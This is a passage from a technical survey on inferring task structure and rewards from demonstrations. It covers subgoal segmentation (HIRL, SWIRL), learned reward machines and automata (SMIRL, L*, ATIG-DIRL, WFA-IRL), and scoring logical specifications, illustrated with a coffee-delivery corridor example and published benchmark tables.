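Reward machines require a lot of computation when a task has many parts that can be done in any order. Suppose an agent must collect N boxes and then go to a station. The machine needs a node for each of the 2^N sets of boxes the agent might have collected so far. The agent may also have to compare up to N! orders. With eight boxes, there are 256 sets and 40,320 orders.

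Levina and colleagues reduce this cost with what they call a coupled reward machine. It splits each node into several coupled nodes, one for each box that the agent could collect next. The agent is in all of these at once, and it learns at two levels:

1. For each box, and for the station, it learns one policy for getting there. It uses the same policy whichever boxes remain, and a single move can improve the policies for all the remaining boxes.
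2. For each coupled node, it keeps an estimate of how many moves it needs to finish the whole task. It usually goes for the box with the lowest estimate and sometimes tries another.

On a grid of 100 cells with eight boxes, an ordinary product MDP has 25,600 combinations of cell and node. The coupled version needs policies for only nine destinations, or 900 combinations of cell and destination. The table of estimates can still grow exponentially, but it holds one number for each coupled node instead of a complete policy.

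Separate policies could bring back the problem of the nearer coffee machine. The algorithm therefore gives a smaller reward for finishing a subtask if the whole episode took longer than the best one so far. Levina and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the agent had to touch several moving balls, and sometimes had to slow down before one ball to be in position for the next. Without the adjustment, the agent settled on worse solutions. They also proved that the full method is still guaranteed to find an optimal policy when the agent can store its values in a table.

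In the box task, the coupled method found an optimal policy with both two and eight boxes. A hierarchical method, which also learned a separate policy for each change of node, was the fastest with two boxes but did not converge on a solution with eight. Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes. Only the coupled method succeeded when a simulated running robot had to visit four positions in any order. With three positions, however, it learned more slowly at first than some of the other methods.

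These experiments measure how well an agent learns a task that someone has already specified. An observer who has only demonstrations must also work out what the subtasks are and whether their order matters.

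## Can a long demonstration be split into subtasks with simple rewards?

The simplest assumption is that a long task is a series of short ones, always in the same order, each with its own reward. Under this assumption, HCHO splits at the coffee machine. The agent wants to reach Coffee in the first part and the Office in the second. No reward on cells can describe the whole walk, but one rewarded cell is enough for each part because the two visits to the Hall now fall in different parts.

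The observer still has to infer where to divide the demonstration and what the goal of each part is. The agent that later performs the task also needs a way to track which part it is in.

### Cutting where the motion changes

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, looked for the cuts in the demonstrator's motion. Their method, hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning (HIRL), assumes that within a subtask the state changes by a fixed linear rule:

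x_(t+1) = A_i x_t + noise

Here x_t is a list of numbers such as position and speed, and the matrix A_i belongs to subtask i. A change of matrix suggests that a new subtask has begun. In physical tasks it often coincides with an important event, such as a gripper touching an object. The method has five steps:

1. Take short windows of consecutive states from all the demonstrations and sort them into clusters, each of which follows roughly one linear rule. The data determine the number of clusters.
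2. Mark a transition wherever a demonstration passes from one cluster to another.
3. Group the marked states across demonstrations. A region where transitions keep happening becomes a subgoal.
4. Add a bit to the state for each subgoal. It switches on when the agent reaches the subgoal, but only if the previous bit is already on.
5. Run maximum entropy IRL with the original features and the bits together.

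Because the bits switch on in order, k subgoals produce only k + 1 combinations instead of 2^k.

Suppose the corridor is a continuous passage. On HCHO the agent walks left, turns round at the coffee machine and walks right, so its motion changes only at Coffee. If the end of the walk counts as the last subgoal, there are two bits, one for reaching Coffee and one for reaching the Office afterwards. Suppose each bit adds 1 to the reward for every move that ends with that bit on. The total reward is then 4 for HCHO, 3 for HCHC, 1 for HOHC and 0 for HOHO, so the demonstrated walk has the highest total.

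HIRL looks for a reward that leads a learner to success sooner, rather than the demonstrator's true reward. Krishnan and colleagues assume that the true reward is just success or failure, which gives a learner little guidance. In their main test, a simulated car had to park between two obstacles while its steering randomly went wrong. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it to the right angle before reversing. After 1,250 practice episodes with HIRL, the car parked successfully 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary IRL and 17 per cent for a policy copied directly from the demonstrations.

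The difference was larger when the car couldn't observe its own speed. It then had to pull forward at some moments and reverse at others in what looked like the same state, like the agent in the Hall. HIRL reached 86 per cent after 2,000 episodes, while ordinary IRL and copying stayed below 10 per cent. The memory seems to matter more here than the inferred reward. A simpler version that used the same subgoals but only rewarded the car for getting closer to the next one learned more slowly but ended with nearly as good a policy.

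### Gauze and a surgical robot

A successor from the same group, *SWIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016), gives each part of the task a separate reward:

R_i(s) = −(s − μ_i)ᵀ C_i (s − μ_i)

where μ_i is the centre of the next subgoal and the matrix C_i sets how much each kind of deviation costs. When the agent reaches the subgoal, it moves on to the next reward. One can fit C_i by maximum entropy IRL, or simply calculate it from how much each feature varied in that part of the demonstrations. The calculation penalises deviations most in the features that the demonstrators kept steady. It requires no record of their actions, and the researchers found it very competitive.

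The journal version of *SWIRL* includes two tasks on a da Vinci surgical robot. In the first, the robot had to pull a sheet of gauze flat. From 15 demonstrations, averaging about 48 actions each, the method found four parts: reaching, grasping, lifting and pulling taut. The score measures how uneven the gauze was over the whole task, so closer to zero is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | −8,210 |
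| Behaviour cloning, whole task | −7,591 |
| Behaviour cloning, each part separately | −3,516 |
| SWIRL, starting from those separate clones | −3,110 |

Most of the improvement came from splitting the task into subtasks, since policies cloned separately for each subtask achieved most of it without any reward. When SWIRL didn't start from these cloned policies, it completed only the first two steps.

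The second task gives better evidence that the rewards help. The robot saw five demonstrations of following a straight line marked on gauze, then had to follow curves. On straight lines, SWIRL and a clone trained only on that part of the task were about equally accurate. On a curve with a radius of 3 cm, SWIRL strayed 0.57 cm from the line and the clone strayed 3.03 cm. SWIRL succeeded in 11 of 15 actual cutting trials on lines of several shapes.

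### How many subgoals are there?

Another way to split a demonstration is to ignore the motion and group actions by the goal each would serve. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) assign every action to a subgoal, which is a single state with a positive reward. Their method uses the same model of a noisy expert as ordinary Bayesian IRL, but the value Q of an action depends only on that action's subgoal.

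With the numbers from the earlier Bayesian example, an agent heading for Coffee turns left 86 per cent of the time. HCHO contains one left turn and one right turn. The best single subgoal puts the reward in the Hall, which makes both turns equally good and gives the pair a probability of 25 per cent. Two subgoals, Coffee for the left turn and the Office for the right, raise that to 74 per cent.

Adding subgoals never makes the fit worse, so the method needs a way to avoid giving every action its own subgoal. Michini and How use a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, named after customers who prefer to sit at busy tables. An action joins an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of actions already there, and starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant η. With η = 1, if six earlier actions belong to one subgoal and three to another, the tenth joins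 the first with probability 0.6, joins the second with probability 0.3, and starts a third with probability 0.1. The algorithm alternates between reassigning actions and redrawing subgoals.

Only states that the demonstrator visited can be subgoals, so the algorithm does all its planning in advance, solving one problem for each of those states. On a grid of 400 cells, this preparation took 15.3 seconds, versus about half a second for three older methods, including Abbeel and Ng's. Each round then took 0.21 seconds, versus 1.2 to 3.3 for the older methods. Arora and Doshi point out that large state spaces and long demonstrations still make the likelihood slow to compute.

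When a single reward generated the demonstrations, the new method did about as well as the others. When the simulated expert visited four places in turn and returned to its starting point, the older methods never learned to reproduce its actions, while the new one found all four subgoals. That test suited the new method because the expert pursued one state after another, as the method assumes.

But the model does not account for time. HCHO and HOHC contain the same two turns in the Hall, so they lead to the same subgoals. Michini and How suggest that an agent could follow the subgoals in the order the demonstrator reached them, but that would restore the fixed sequence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) proposes a new subgoal framework to address the model's shortcomings.

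### Telling the learner the steps

A short description of the task makes it much easier to find where to split a demonstration. In *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023), each demonstration comes with a description such as "collect-wood then craft-boat". The learner isn't given the meanings of the terms or the points where each step ends. For each term, it trains a classifier that estimates from a state whether the step is complete.

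The learner uses a planner to calculate how efficient each observed action would be for the rest of the described task, given its current guess about what the terms mean. It then uses dynamic programming to find the cuts that make the most sense of the demonstration, adjusts the classifiers, and repeats. A cut is plausible only if the current step is complete and the next one isn't. The demonstrator may make early progress on a later step, for example by picking up wood on the way to a gold mine, as long as the steps finish in the right order.

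Luo and colleagues compared their method with others in a crafting game on a grid and in a simulated playroom. Every method had 400 demonstrations per training task. The table gives the share of tasks completed, first for familiar task descriptions and then for new combinations of steps:

| Method | Crafting, familiar | Crafting, new | Playroom, familiar | Playroom, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational subgoals | 99.6% | 97.8% | 82.0% | 78.2% |
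| Maximum entropy IRL | 36.5% | 1.8% | 28.3% | 9.6% |
| Cloning | 11.2% | 0.8% | 15.8% | 4.8% |
| Cloning with the task structure | 5.2% | 0.3% | 38.2% | 31.5% |

The new method had the advantages of a description already converted into a graph of steps and a planner with a model of the environment. IRL had to interpret the description with a neural network, and the clones had no model of the environment, so the comparison can't show how much each advantage contributed.

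The learned subgoals also help when someone names only the final goal. The learner counts how often one step came before another in the demonstrations, and uses these counts to propose a plan. For goals that needed four or five steps, the planner examined 4,311 possibilities to reach a 70 per cent success rate, compared with 19,220 for a search without subgoals. The planner did worse than the search without subgoals when it had the subgoals but not the counts, perhaps because it spent time on senseless plans.

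### Robots that watch video

In recent work, robotics researchers often describe the steps in ordinary language and use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on both images and text, to score the robot's progress. In *RMTL* (2026), scoring the robot against one description of the final goal produced a reward that barely changed as the robot worked. Using three short descriptions instead (approach, align, grasp) produced a reward that rose within each stage.

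Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, learned a reward from video that people or simple programs had divided into subtasks. During practice, their method identifies the current subtask by matching recent video with written descriptions of the subtasks. On a real furniture assembly task, 150 practice episodes raised the robot's average from 1.10 to 2.45 completed subtasks per attempt. An adversarial method with a separate discriminator for each subtask improved only from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person told it the current subtask. According to *SARM* (2025), the matching becomes unreliable when two subtasks have similar descriptions.

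*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids task-specific descriptions by recognising 21 basic actions, such as pouring and pulling, that recur across tasks. Without this recognition step, the mean squared error in estimated progress rose from 0.020 to 0.034. With the full system, a robot's success rate rose from 58 to 100 per cent at folding shorts and from 50 to 90 per cent at cleaning a whiteboard. People labelled about 100 of the robot's attempts in the process.

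In November 2026, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, estimated progress as

P = (k + p) / K

where K is the number of subtasks, k the number completed and p the progress on the current one. If a robot has finished six of nine steps in building a model aeroplane and is halfway through inserting a screw, its progress is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9, since the earlier steps still count. The reward is the change in P, which without discounting is a form of potential-based shaping. On 50 tasks absent from the training data, the error was 20.7 per cent lower than that of the best competing model.

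These models measure progress through a list of steps that people supply, which is a narrower problem than inferring what a demonstrator wants. People also marked the boundaries in Grana's training videos. *PDRVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to divide demonstrations automatically, but it trains a policy on them instead of a reward.

### Where a fixed sequence goes wrong

Suppose half the demonstrators bring coffee to the Office and half bring tea. SWIRL assumes that every demonstration passes through the same subgoals, and discards any subgoal missing from even one demonstration. It would discard both drinks and send the agent to the Office empty-handed. If it kept both, they would form one sequence, and the agent would have to fetch a coffee and a tea every time. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) allows for either drink by inferring several alternative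 sequences from a set of demonstrations. Luo and colleagues' descriptions can include "or", but someone has to write it in. An instruction to keep delivering until the orders run out requires an automaton with a loop, because neither a longer sequence nor a larger set of sequences can express it.

Cuts based on motion can also be wrong because a change in dynamics need not be a change of goal. On HOHO, the agent turns round in the Office and again in the Hall, but the Hall is not a goal, only the sole route back to the Office. Krishnan and colleagues built a similar counterexample with a ball rolling across a tilting table. The ball follows a new linear rule after every bounce off an obstacle, so HIRL found far too many subtasks and learned more slowly than ordinary IRL, though its best policy was still better. Cuts based on motion can also miss a subgoal, as when someone walks past a checkpoint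 at a steady pace.

A misplaced cut affects the rewards on both sides because it changes the data for each. If the learner cuts HCHO in the Hall instead of at Coffee, the subgoals become the Hall and then the Office, and HOHO satisfies both without getting coffee. In Grana, choosing the ninth subtask when the robot is still on the seventh raises the estimate from 6.5/9 to at least 8/9. But some errors are harmless. In one of Michini and How's tests, the subgoals were already correct when the algorithm had still not settled which subgoal some actions served.

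A fixed sequence is often enough for assembly or surgery, where the steps must follow one order and each ends with a physical event that every successful demonstration contains. For such tasks, SWIRL needed only 5 to 15 demonstrations. An unnecessary subgoal on the demonstrated route usually just slows learning. In a maze with only one route to the exit, HIRL learned 60 per cent more slowly than ordinary IRL. An unnecessary subgoal becomes a serious problem when the environment changes, because a new obstacle at the subgoal's location can stop the agent from finishing a task that is still possible.

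## Does learning a task automaton first make the reward learnable?

In the corridor example, an observer who has the right automaton can infer the reward for delivering coffee by running ordinary IRL on the product MDP. We wrote that automaton ourselves, but a learner that has only demonstrations must find it first. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) introduces SMIRL, a method that learns a task's structure, or "structural motif", as a finite automaton before fitting a reward.

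As with a reward machine, someone has to supply the labelling function. This function gives the learner the events at each step of a demonstration, but not the automaton's nodes, the transitions between them or the rewards.

### Predicting the next event

SMIRL looks for an automaton whose current node, together with the current label, narrows down which label comes next. It minimises

Σ log |N(u, l)|

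summed over every step of every demonstration. Here u is the node at that step, l is the label, and N(u, l) is the set of labels that ever follow this combination in the demonstrations. If only one label ever follows, the step adds log 1 = 0. If two labels do, it adds log 2, or about 0.69, however rare one of them is.

In the corridor, the labels are coffee, office and nothing (the Hall). These are the totals for a walk with one delivery and a walk with two:

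| Automaton | HCHO | HCHOHCHO |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Two nodes, coffee switches to the second for good | 0 | 2.08 |
| Two nodes, coffee switches to the second and office switches back | 0 | 0 |

With one node, either coffee or the Office can follow the Hall, so every visit to the Hall adds 0.69. A second node separates the visits with coffee from those without. Both two-node automata fit HCHO perfectly because it ends at the Office and doesn't show what should happen after a delivery, so the longer walk is needed to reveal the loop.

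Toro Icarte and colleagues devised this objective in 2019 for agents that receive rewards but can't see everything that matters. In one test, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The smallest machine that reproduces the reward has one node, which gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and stores nothing about earlier events. They instead chose machines by how well they predict the next event, because finding the machine whose best policy earns the most reward would mean computing a policy for every candidate. The best machine by this measure has four nodes: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. Since the objective uses only labels, SMIRL can apply it to demonstrations without rewards.

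To minimise the objective, SMIRL uses tabu search:

1. Start from a random automaton with no more than a chosen number of nodes.
2. Score every automaton that differs from it in exactly one transition.
3. Move to the best of these that is not on a list of recently visited automata, even if it is worse than the current one.
4. Repeat, and keep the best automaton found along the way.

The list stops the search from going straight back to a dead end. In a later comparison on 120 problems, Toro Icarte and colleagues usually got better results on large problems by dropping the list and restarting from a new random automaton whenever the search got stuck. The improvement was small, about 1 to 2 per cent on the largest cookie problems.

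### Fitting the reward

Once the search is over, the learner runs each demonstration through the automaton and records the node beside every observation. With the second automaton in the table, HCHO becomes (Hall, no coffee), (Coffee, has coffee), (Hall, has coffee), (Office, has coffee). The reward has one weight for each pair of node and event. SMIRL fits these weights by maximum entropy IRL. In the corridor, with all weights at 0, the first gradient looks like this:

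| Pair | Demonstrated visits | Expected visits | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, has coffee | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Office, has coffee | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Office, no coffee | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The learner raises the reward for reaching the Office with a coffee and lowers the reward for arriving without one. Without the automaton, both cases would share one reward and their gradients would cancel, as they did when maximum entropy IRL learned nothing from a thousand perfect deliveries.

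### Errands in an office

Saqur and colleagues first tested SMIRL on a simulated office of 108 cells, with a coffee machine, a mail point, an office, four places marked A to D, and obstacles. In the simplest of the five tasks, the agent had to reach D. In the others, it had to bring coffee to the office, bring mail, bring both, or patrol A, B, C and D in order. After each completed trip, the simulated expert took some random steps and started again, so the demonstrations contained repeated trips.

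Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum entropy IRL and SMIRL all learned to reach D, and SMIRL needed the fewest rounds. Only SMIRL succeeded on the four sequential tasks.

The two older methods had no memory, so their failure is expected from the corridor argument. The experiment confirms that memory helps with ordered tasks, but it cannot show whether an automaton is a good form of memory, because it did not compare the automaton with a clock, a bit for each place or a recurrent network.

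The learned automata also included some incidental parts of the expert's behavior. Four nodes are enough for delivering both coffee and mail, but SMIRL learned an automaton with six. The expert happened to pass D on the way to the coffee machine, and the automaton includes a step for that. This automaton still led to the right goal on this map, but if D were somewhere else, the extra step might send the agent on a detour or leave the automaton in the wrong node.

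This is a risk of using the objective on experts. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, any machine that remembers everything relevant about the environment minimises the objective. But the proof requires an agent that tries every action in every situation. An agent wandering at random in the corridor may turn either way from the Hall whatever it did before, so a second node doesn't help to predict its next event. A second node helps only because the expert chooses differently once it has a coffee. The objective therefore picks up regularities in the expert's behaviour, whether they come from the task or from the shortest route. Saqur and colleagues assume that the learned automaton is adequate before they fit the reward.

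### A robot arm and a seven-node task

The second set of tests used a simulated arm with two joints and four coloured balls as targets. The labelling function registered a touch when the fingertip came close enough to a ball. In one task, the arm had to touch the red or the green ball and then the blue one. In another, it had to touch the blue ball, or go to the red one if a random "cancel" signal occurred. In a third, it had to touch all four balls in a fixed order. A composite task combined these kinds of conditions.

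Saqur and colleagues gave each method 16 demonstrations and trained it with three random seeds. The baselines, f-IRL and a maximum entropy method, earned only the partial reward for reaching the final ball. SMIRL learned the first three tasks but did worse than the baselines on the composite one.

The automaton for the composite task needs seven nodes, while the one for the choice between red and green needs only three. If at most one event can happen at a time, there are six possible labels: four balls, the cancel signal and nothing. An automaton with three nodes then has 18 transitions, each with three possible destinations, which makes about 390 million automata. With seven nodes there are 42 transitions and about 3 × 10³⁵ automata. Saqur and colleagues suspect that the search returned a wrong automaton and think more data would not have helped.

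A wrong automaton can evidently be worse than none, because the reward learner treats the automaton's nodes as fixed. It can't correct them and can only find the weights that best fit an incorrect model of the task.

### Asking which sequences count

Successful demonstrations are weak evidence about what an automaton should reject. After watching walks with up to ten deliveries, an observer can't tell whether the agent may deliver any number of coffees or at most ten. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) recounts Gold's more general result that no learner can be sure of eventually identifying every regular language (a set of sequences that some finite automaton accepts) from accepted sequences alone. Examples of rejected sequences remove this obstacle, but finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method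 that always works.

The problem is much easier if the learner can ask questions. In Dana Angluin's L∗ algorithm, published in 1987, the learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether the automaton should accept a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either agrees or gives a counterexample, a sequence the proposal gets wrong. *DFA learning*, lecture notes from the University of Oxford, states that the number of queries L∗ needs is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton. According to Fisman, no algorithm can learn all regular languages in polynomial time with only one of the two kinds of query.

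L∗ works by asking what could still happen. Two histories need different nodes if some continuation completes the task after one of them but not after the other. Suppose the task in the corridor is complete once the agent has delivered a coffee. The algorithm first asks about an empty history, a visit to Coffee and a visit to the Office. None of these completes the task, so it proposes an automaton with one node that never accepts anything. The teacher replies with a counterexample, Coffee and then Office. L∗ now also asks what happens if a visit to the Office follows each history:

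| Visits so far | Complete already? | Complete after a further visit to the Office? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Office | No | No |
| Coffee | No | Yes |
| Coffee, Office | Yes | Yes |

The first two histories have the same answers, so they share a node. The resulting automaton has three nodes: no coffee, has coffee, and delivered. L∗ learns it after 11 membership queries and one counterexample.

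### A demonstrator who answers questions

Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built IRL around this algorithm. Their method, ATIG-DIRL, works as follows:

1. L∗ asks about sequences of subgoals. The demonstrator tries each one in the environment, which reports whether it completed the task. For each sequence that did, the demonstrator records several demonstrations.
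2. L∗ proposes an automaton.
3. The learner fits a reward on the product MDP, using the soft Bellman equations and a neural network.
4. If the resulting policy completes the task often enough, the method stops. Otherwise it simulates runs until it finds a sequence on which the automaton and the environment disagree, gives this to L∗ as a counterexample, and goes back to step 1.

The fourth step replaces the equivalence query, which Memarian and colleagues call a conjecture query. The demonstrator never has to inspect an automaton and judge whether it is correct, which few people could do, but the method may accept an automaton whose errors rarely affect the policy.

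The tests used a simulated aircraft that moves over a grid of buildings, trees, barrels, stones and other objects. A three-by-three block with more than six buildings counts as a building region, and the same rule defines tree, barrel and stone regions. The reward network's inputs are the objects in the seven-by-seven square around the aircraft, the current node and the action. It doesn't receive the region labels directly, so it has to learn what a building region looks like.

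In the hardest of the three tasks, the aircraft had to visit building, tree, barrel and stone regions in that order and then a building region again. Any departure from this order meant permanent failure. ATIG-DIRL found the correct automaton for every task in at most three rounds. One of its earlier proposals for the hardest task contained the right sequence but treated departures from it as recoverable, and a counterexample corrected this.

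Memarian and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy IRL without memory, and with a version that has one memory bit for each type of region. They trained every method on one map and tested it on ten new ones. The table gives the average success rate:

| Method | Simplest task | Five-stage task |
|---|---|---|
| ATIG-DIRL | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Memory bits | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| No memory | 0.002 | 0.003 |

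This is a better test of the automaton than SMIRL's because one of the baselines has memory. On the simplest task, the memory bits account for nearly all the improvement. The automaton makes a large difference only on the five-stage task.

Memarian and colleagues attribute that difference mainly to the second visit to a building region, which the bits can't record, but this explanation is incomplete. On the correct route, all four bits are on only after the aircraft has visited the stones, when it still has to return to the buildings, so the bits distinguish every stage until the task is finished. They can't show whether that last visit has happened, which would matter if the aircraft keeps flying afterwards. The low score may also come from how the method fitted its reward, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from what the bits can't record.

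The automaton was also learned from more information than successful demonstrations contain, because L∗ used sequences that failed. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, object that the answers to the queries implicitly reveal the reward, which in ATIG-DIRL is in effect 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator also has to try sequences that may fail, which is harmless in a simulator but could injure a patient in surgery.

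### Learning from recorded failures

A learner can also get negative examples from a stock of failed attempts, with no teacher to question. Wang and Atanasov (2021), in *WFA-IRL*, use these to learn a weighted finite automaton. An ordinary automaton is in one node at a time, whereas a weighted one keeps a list of numbers. Each event multiplies the list by a matrix, and a weighted sum at the end gives the whole sequence a score:

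h = α₀ᵀ W₁ W₂ … W_T β

where α₀ is the starting list, W_t is the matrix for the event at step t, and β contains the final weights. The attempt counts as a success if h reaches a known threshold. If the list always contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the 1 marks the current node and the automaton is an ordinary one.

The learner finds the matrices with linear algebra instead of a search. It builds a table, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for each beginning of a sequence and a column for each ending. Each entry is the score of the two joined together. L∗ used the same kind of table, with yes and no as the scores. The rank of the full table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others, and it equals the length of the list that the automaton needs. For a single coffee delivery the rank is 3, which is also the number of nodes that L∗ found.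 The learner then splits the table into two factors with a standard technique called singular value decomposition, which yields α₀, β and the matrices.

The second stage trains a neural network to assign a cost to each move, so that the expert's actions become more probable than the alternatives. The learner plans with Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph whose nodes each pair a state with the automaton's list of numbers, and a path ends as soon as its score reaches the threshold. The automaton therefore determines when the task is over, as the known destination does in Google Maps, and the learned costs only have to account for the route.

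Wang and Atanasov tested this on three tasks in small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the second, it had to go through a series of doors. In the third, it had to move a ball that blocked a door, unlock the door with a key and pick up a box. For each task, the learner had 32 successful demonstrations and 128 failed attempts by an agent that moved at random. The table gives the average return on 64 new maps per task, with demonstrations from a perfect expert:

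| Method | Key and door | Several doors | Blocked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.364 | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| GAIL | 0.483 | 0.274 | 0.342 |
| WFA-IRL without the automaton | 0.683 | 0.652 | 0.566 |
| WFA-IRL | 0.797 | 0.776 | 0.733 |
| Expert | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.734 |

The version without the automaton keeps the planner and the cost network, and ends a path when the agent reaches a goal state. Most of the advantage over cloning therefore comes from planning. The automaton adds 0.11 to 0.17, or 0.15 to 0.21 when the expert is noisy.

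This comparison isolates the automaton's effect better than those for SMIRL and ATIG-DIRL, but its tasks didn't strictly require an automaton. The agent's state includes the map layout and the object the agent is carrying, so it already records whether the agent has the key, unlike the corridor's cells. The experiment shows that an automaton can help even when a reward on states could describe the task. It doesn't test the harder case, where a reward on states isn't enough.

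Wang and Atanasov also describe a failure like SMIRL's detour past D. In the blocked-door demonstrations, the expert always moved the ball before picking up the key. On one test map, it was quicker to carry the key towards the door first. No demonstration had succeeded in that order, so the automaton didn't count it as a success and the agent took the longer route. Noisy experts show more variety, but they make the automaton larger. The best automata kept 5 to 7 numbers with perfect demonstrations and 9 to 11 with noisy ones.

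### Finding the automaton and the reward together

SMIRL fixes the automaton before considering any reward, so it can't test whether an extra node makes the expert's behaviour more sensible. Topper and colleagues consider both at once, without a teacher or recorded failures. Each candidate in their method is a complete reward machine, with its transitions and rewards specified. For each one, the learner forms the product MDP, computes the value of each action, and calculates how probable the expert's choices would be under the same noisy-expert model as Bayesian IRL.

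By this standard, a walk past D needs no explanation if D lies on the shortest route to the coffee machine, since any agent heading for coffee would go that way. But the learner has to solve a planning problem for every candidate, while SMIRL only has to count labels.

A learner can average the rewards in an ordinary Bayesian posterior, but it isn't clear what the average of two automata would mean. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the most probable automaton. They use simulated annealing, a random search that accepts many changes for the worse at first and fewer as it goes on. Changing one transition at a time left the search stuck, so it changes many at once at the start and only one or two towards the end. The prior favours transitions that give no reward and stay in the same node.

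They tried the method on three small grids, each with 100 to 1,000 demonstration runs:

| Task | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, drying off first if wet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak coffee for 1 or strong coffee for 2 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could beat the expert because the expert made random mistakes and the learner did not. In the third task, the method had to infer how much each delivery was worth, which an automaton that only accepts or rejects can't represent.

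However, Topper and colleagues helped the learner by telling it how many nodes the true machine had (three or four) and which reward values were possible. They also tested each reward only on the grid where it was learned, so the results don't show whether it would transfer to another grid.

### Where the events come from

Every method so far starts with a list of events and a reliable way to detect them. Saqur and colleagues acknowledge that such perfect sensing may not be available in every environment. For the robot arm, the labels marked touching a coloured ball as a meaningful event, which is a large part of the task description.

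Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call the dependence on a predefined labelling function a "critical bottleneck" and learn the labels together with the reward machine. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) starts from camera images of demonstrations, such as an expert building a pyramid from blocks. It extracts visual features from each frame, clusters similar frames, and builds a reward machine with the clusters as subgoals. This removes the need for hand-written events, but some clusters may not be actual goals of the task. If the expert always rests the gripper in the same spot between blocks, those frames may form a cluster, and the machine could then require an unnecessary pause.

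## Can the task be inferred as a rule instead of a numerical reward?

SMIRL and ATIG-DIRL learn an automaton and then fit a numerical reward on top of it. For the ordered task in the corridor, the numerical reward adds little, because the agent either delivers a coffee or doesn't. We can therefore treat the task as a yes-or-no property of the whole trajectory and infer that property directly. Researchers call this property a specification, but we will mostly call it a rule.

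Rules can be combined in the same way as sentences. A trajectory satisfies "A and B" if it satisfies both rules, "A or B" if it satisfies at least one, and "A then B" if it satisfies A first and B afterwards.

### Adding rewards and joining rules

Suppose the agent in the corridor can also wait in the Hall. Ann wants it to visit Coffee at some point and demonstrates HCHC. Ben wants it to visit the Office at some point and demonstrates HOHO. Here are two rewards that fit their demonstrations, and the sum of the two:

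| Cell | Ann's reward | Ben's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office | −2 | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the sum waits in the Hall for the whole episode, which neither Ann nor Ben wanted. The two values of −2 cause this, and the demonstrations don't support them. Ann never went to the Office, so any value below 1 for the Office fits her walk. The scale is also arbitrary, because tripling Ann's reward fits her behaviour just as well. But the best walk then becomes HCHC, and Ben gets nothing.

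Joining the two rules with "and" leaves HCHO and HOHC, which give both people what they asked for. Joining them with "then" leaves only HCHO. The learner still has to infer the right rules. If it had inferred from HCHC that Ann wanted the agent to stay out of the Office, no walk would satisfy both rules. A planner can detect that contradiction, but adding rewards would hide it, because some walk always has the highest total, even if that walk makes no sense.

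Even a single learned reward can fail when the map changes. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which maximum entropy IRL is used to learn a reward for reaching a charging tile without touching lava. On the original grid, an agent with a discount factor of 0.69 did this. After one charging tile was removed, the same reward gave the highest discounted total to a route through the lava. The rule "recharge, and never touch lava" excludes that route on any map.

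Joining rules also reduces the training needed. A robot that knows M behaviours can receive M^K instructions to perform K of them in order, which is 100,000 for ten behaviours and five steps. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) therefore learns only the individual behaviours from demonstrations and adds the rule at deployment.

### Scoring a rule against random behaviour

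Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues look for the most probable rule given the demonstrations. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and q the share of random trajectories that would. Among all distributions over trajectories that satisfy the rule with probability p, they choose the one with maximum entropy. This makes each successful trajectory p/q times as probable as it would be under random actions, and each failed one (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations, compared with random behaviour, is therefore

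D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

With n demonstrations, the posterior probability of the rule is roughly proportional to exp(nD) if p is at least q. Without this condition, every rule would have the same score as its opposite.

In the original corridor, without waiting, suppose nine demonstrations are HCHO and one is a mistaken HOHC:

| Rule | p | q | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any walk will do | 1 | 1 | 0 |
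| Visit the Office | 1 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Visit both rooms | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Visit Coffee, then the Office | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

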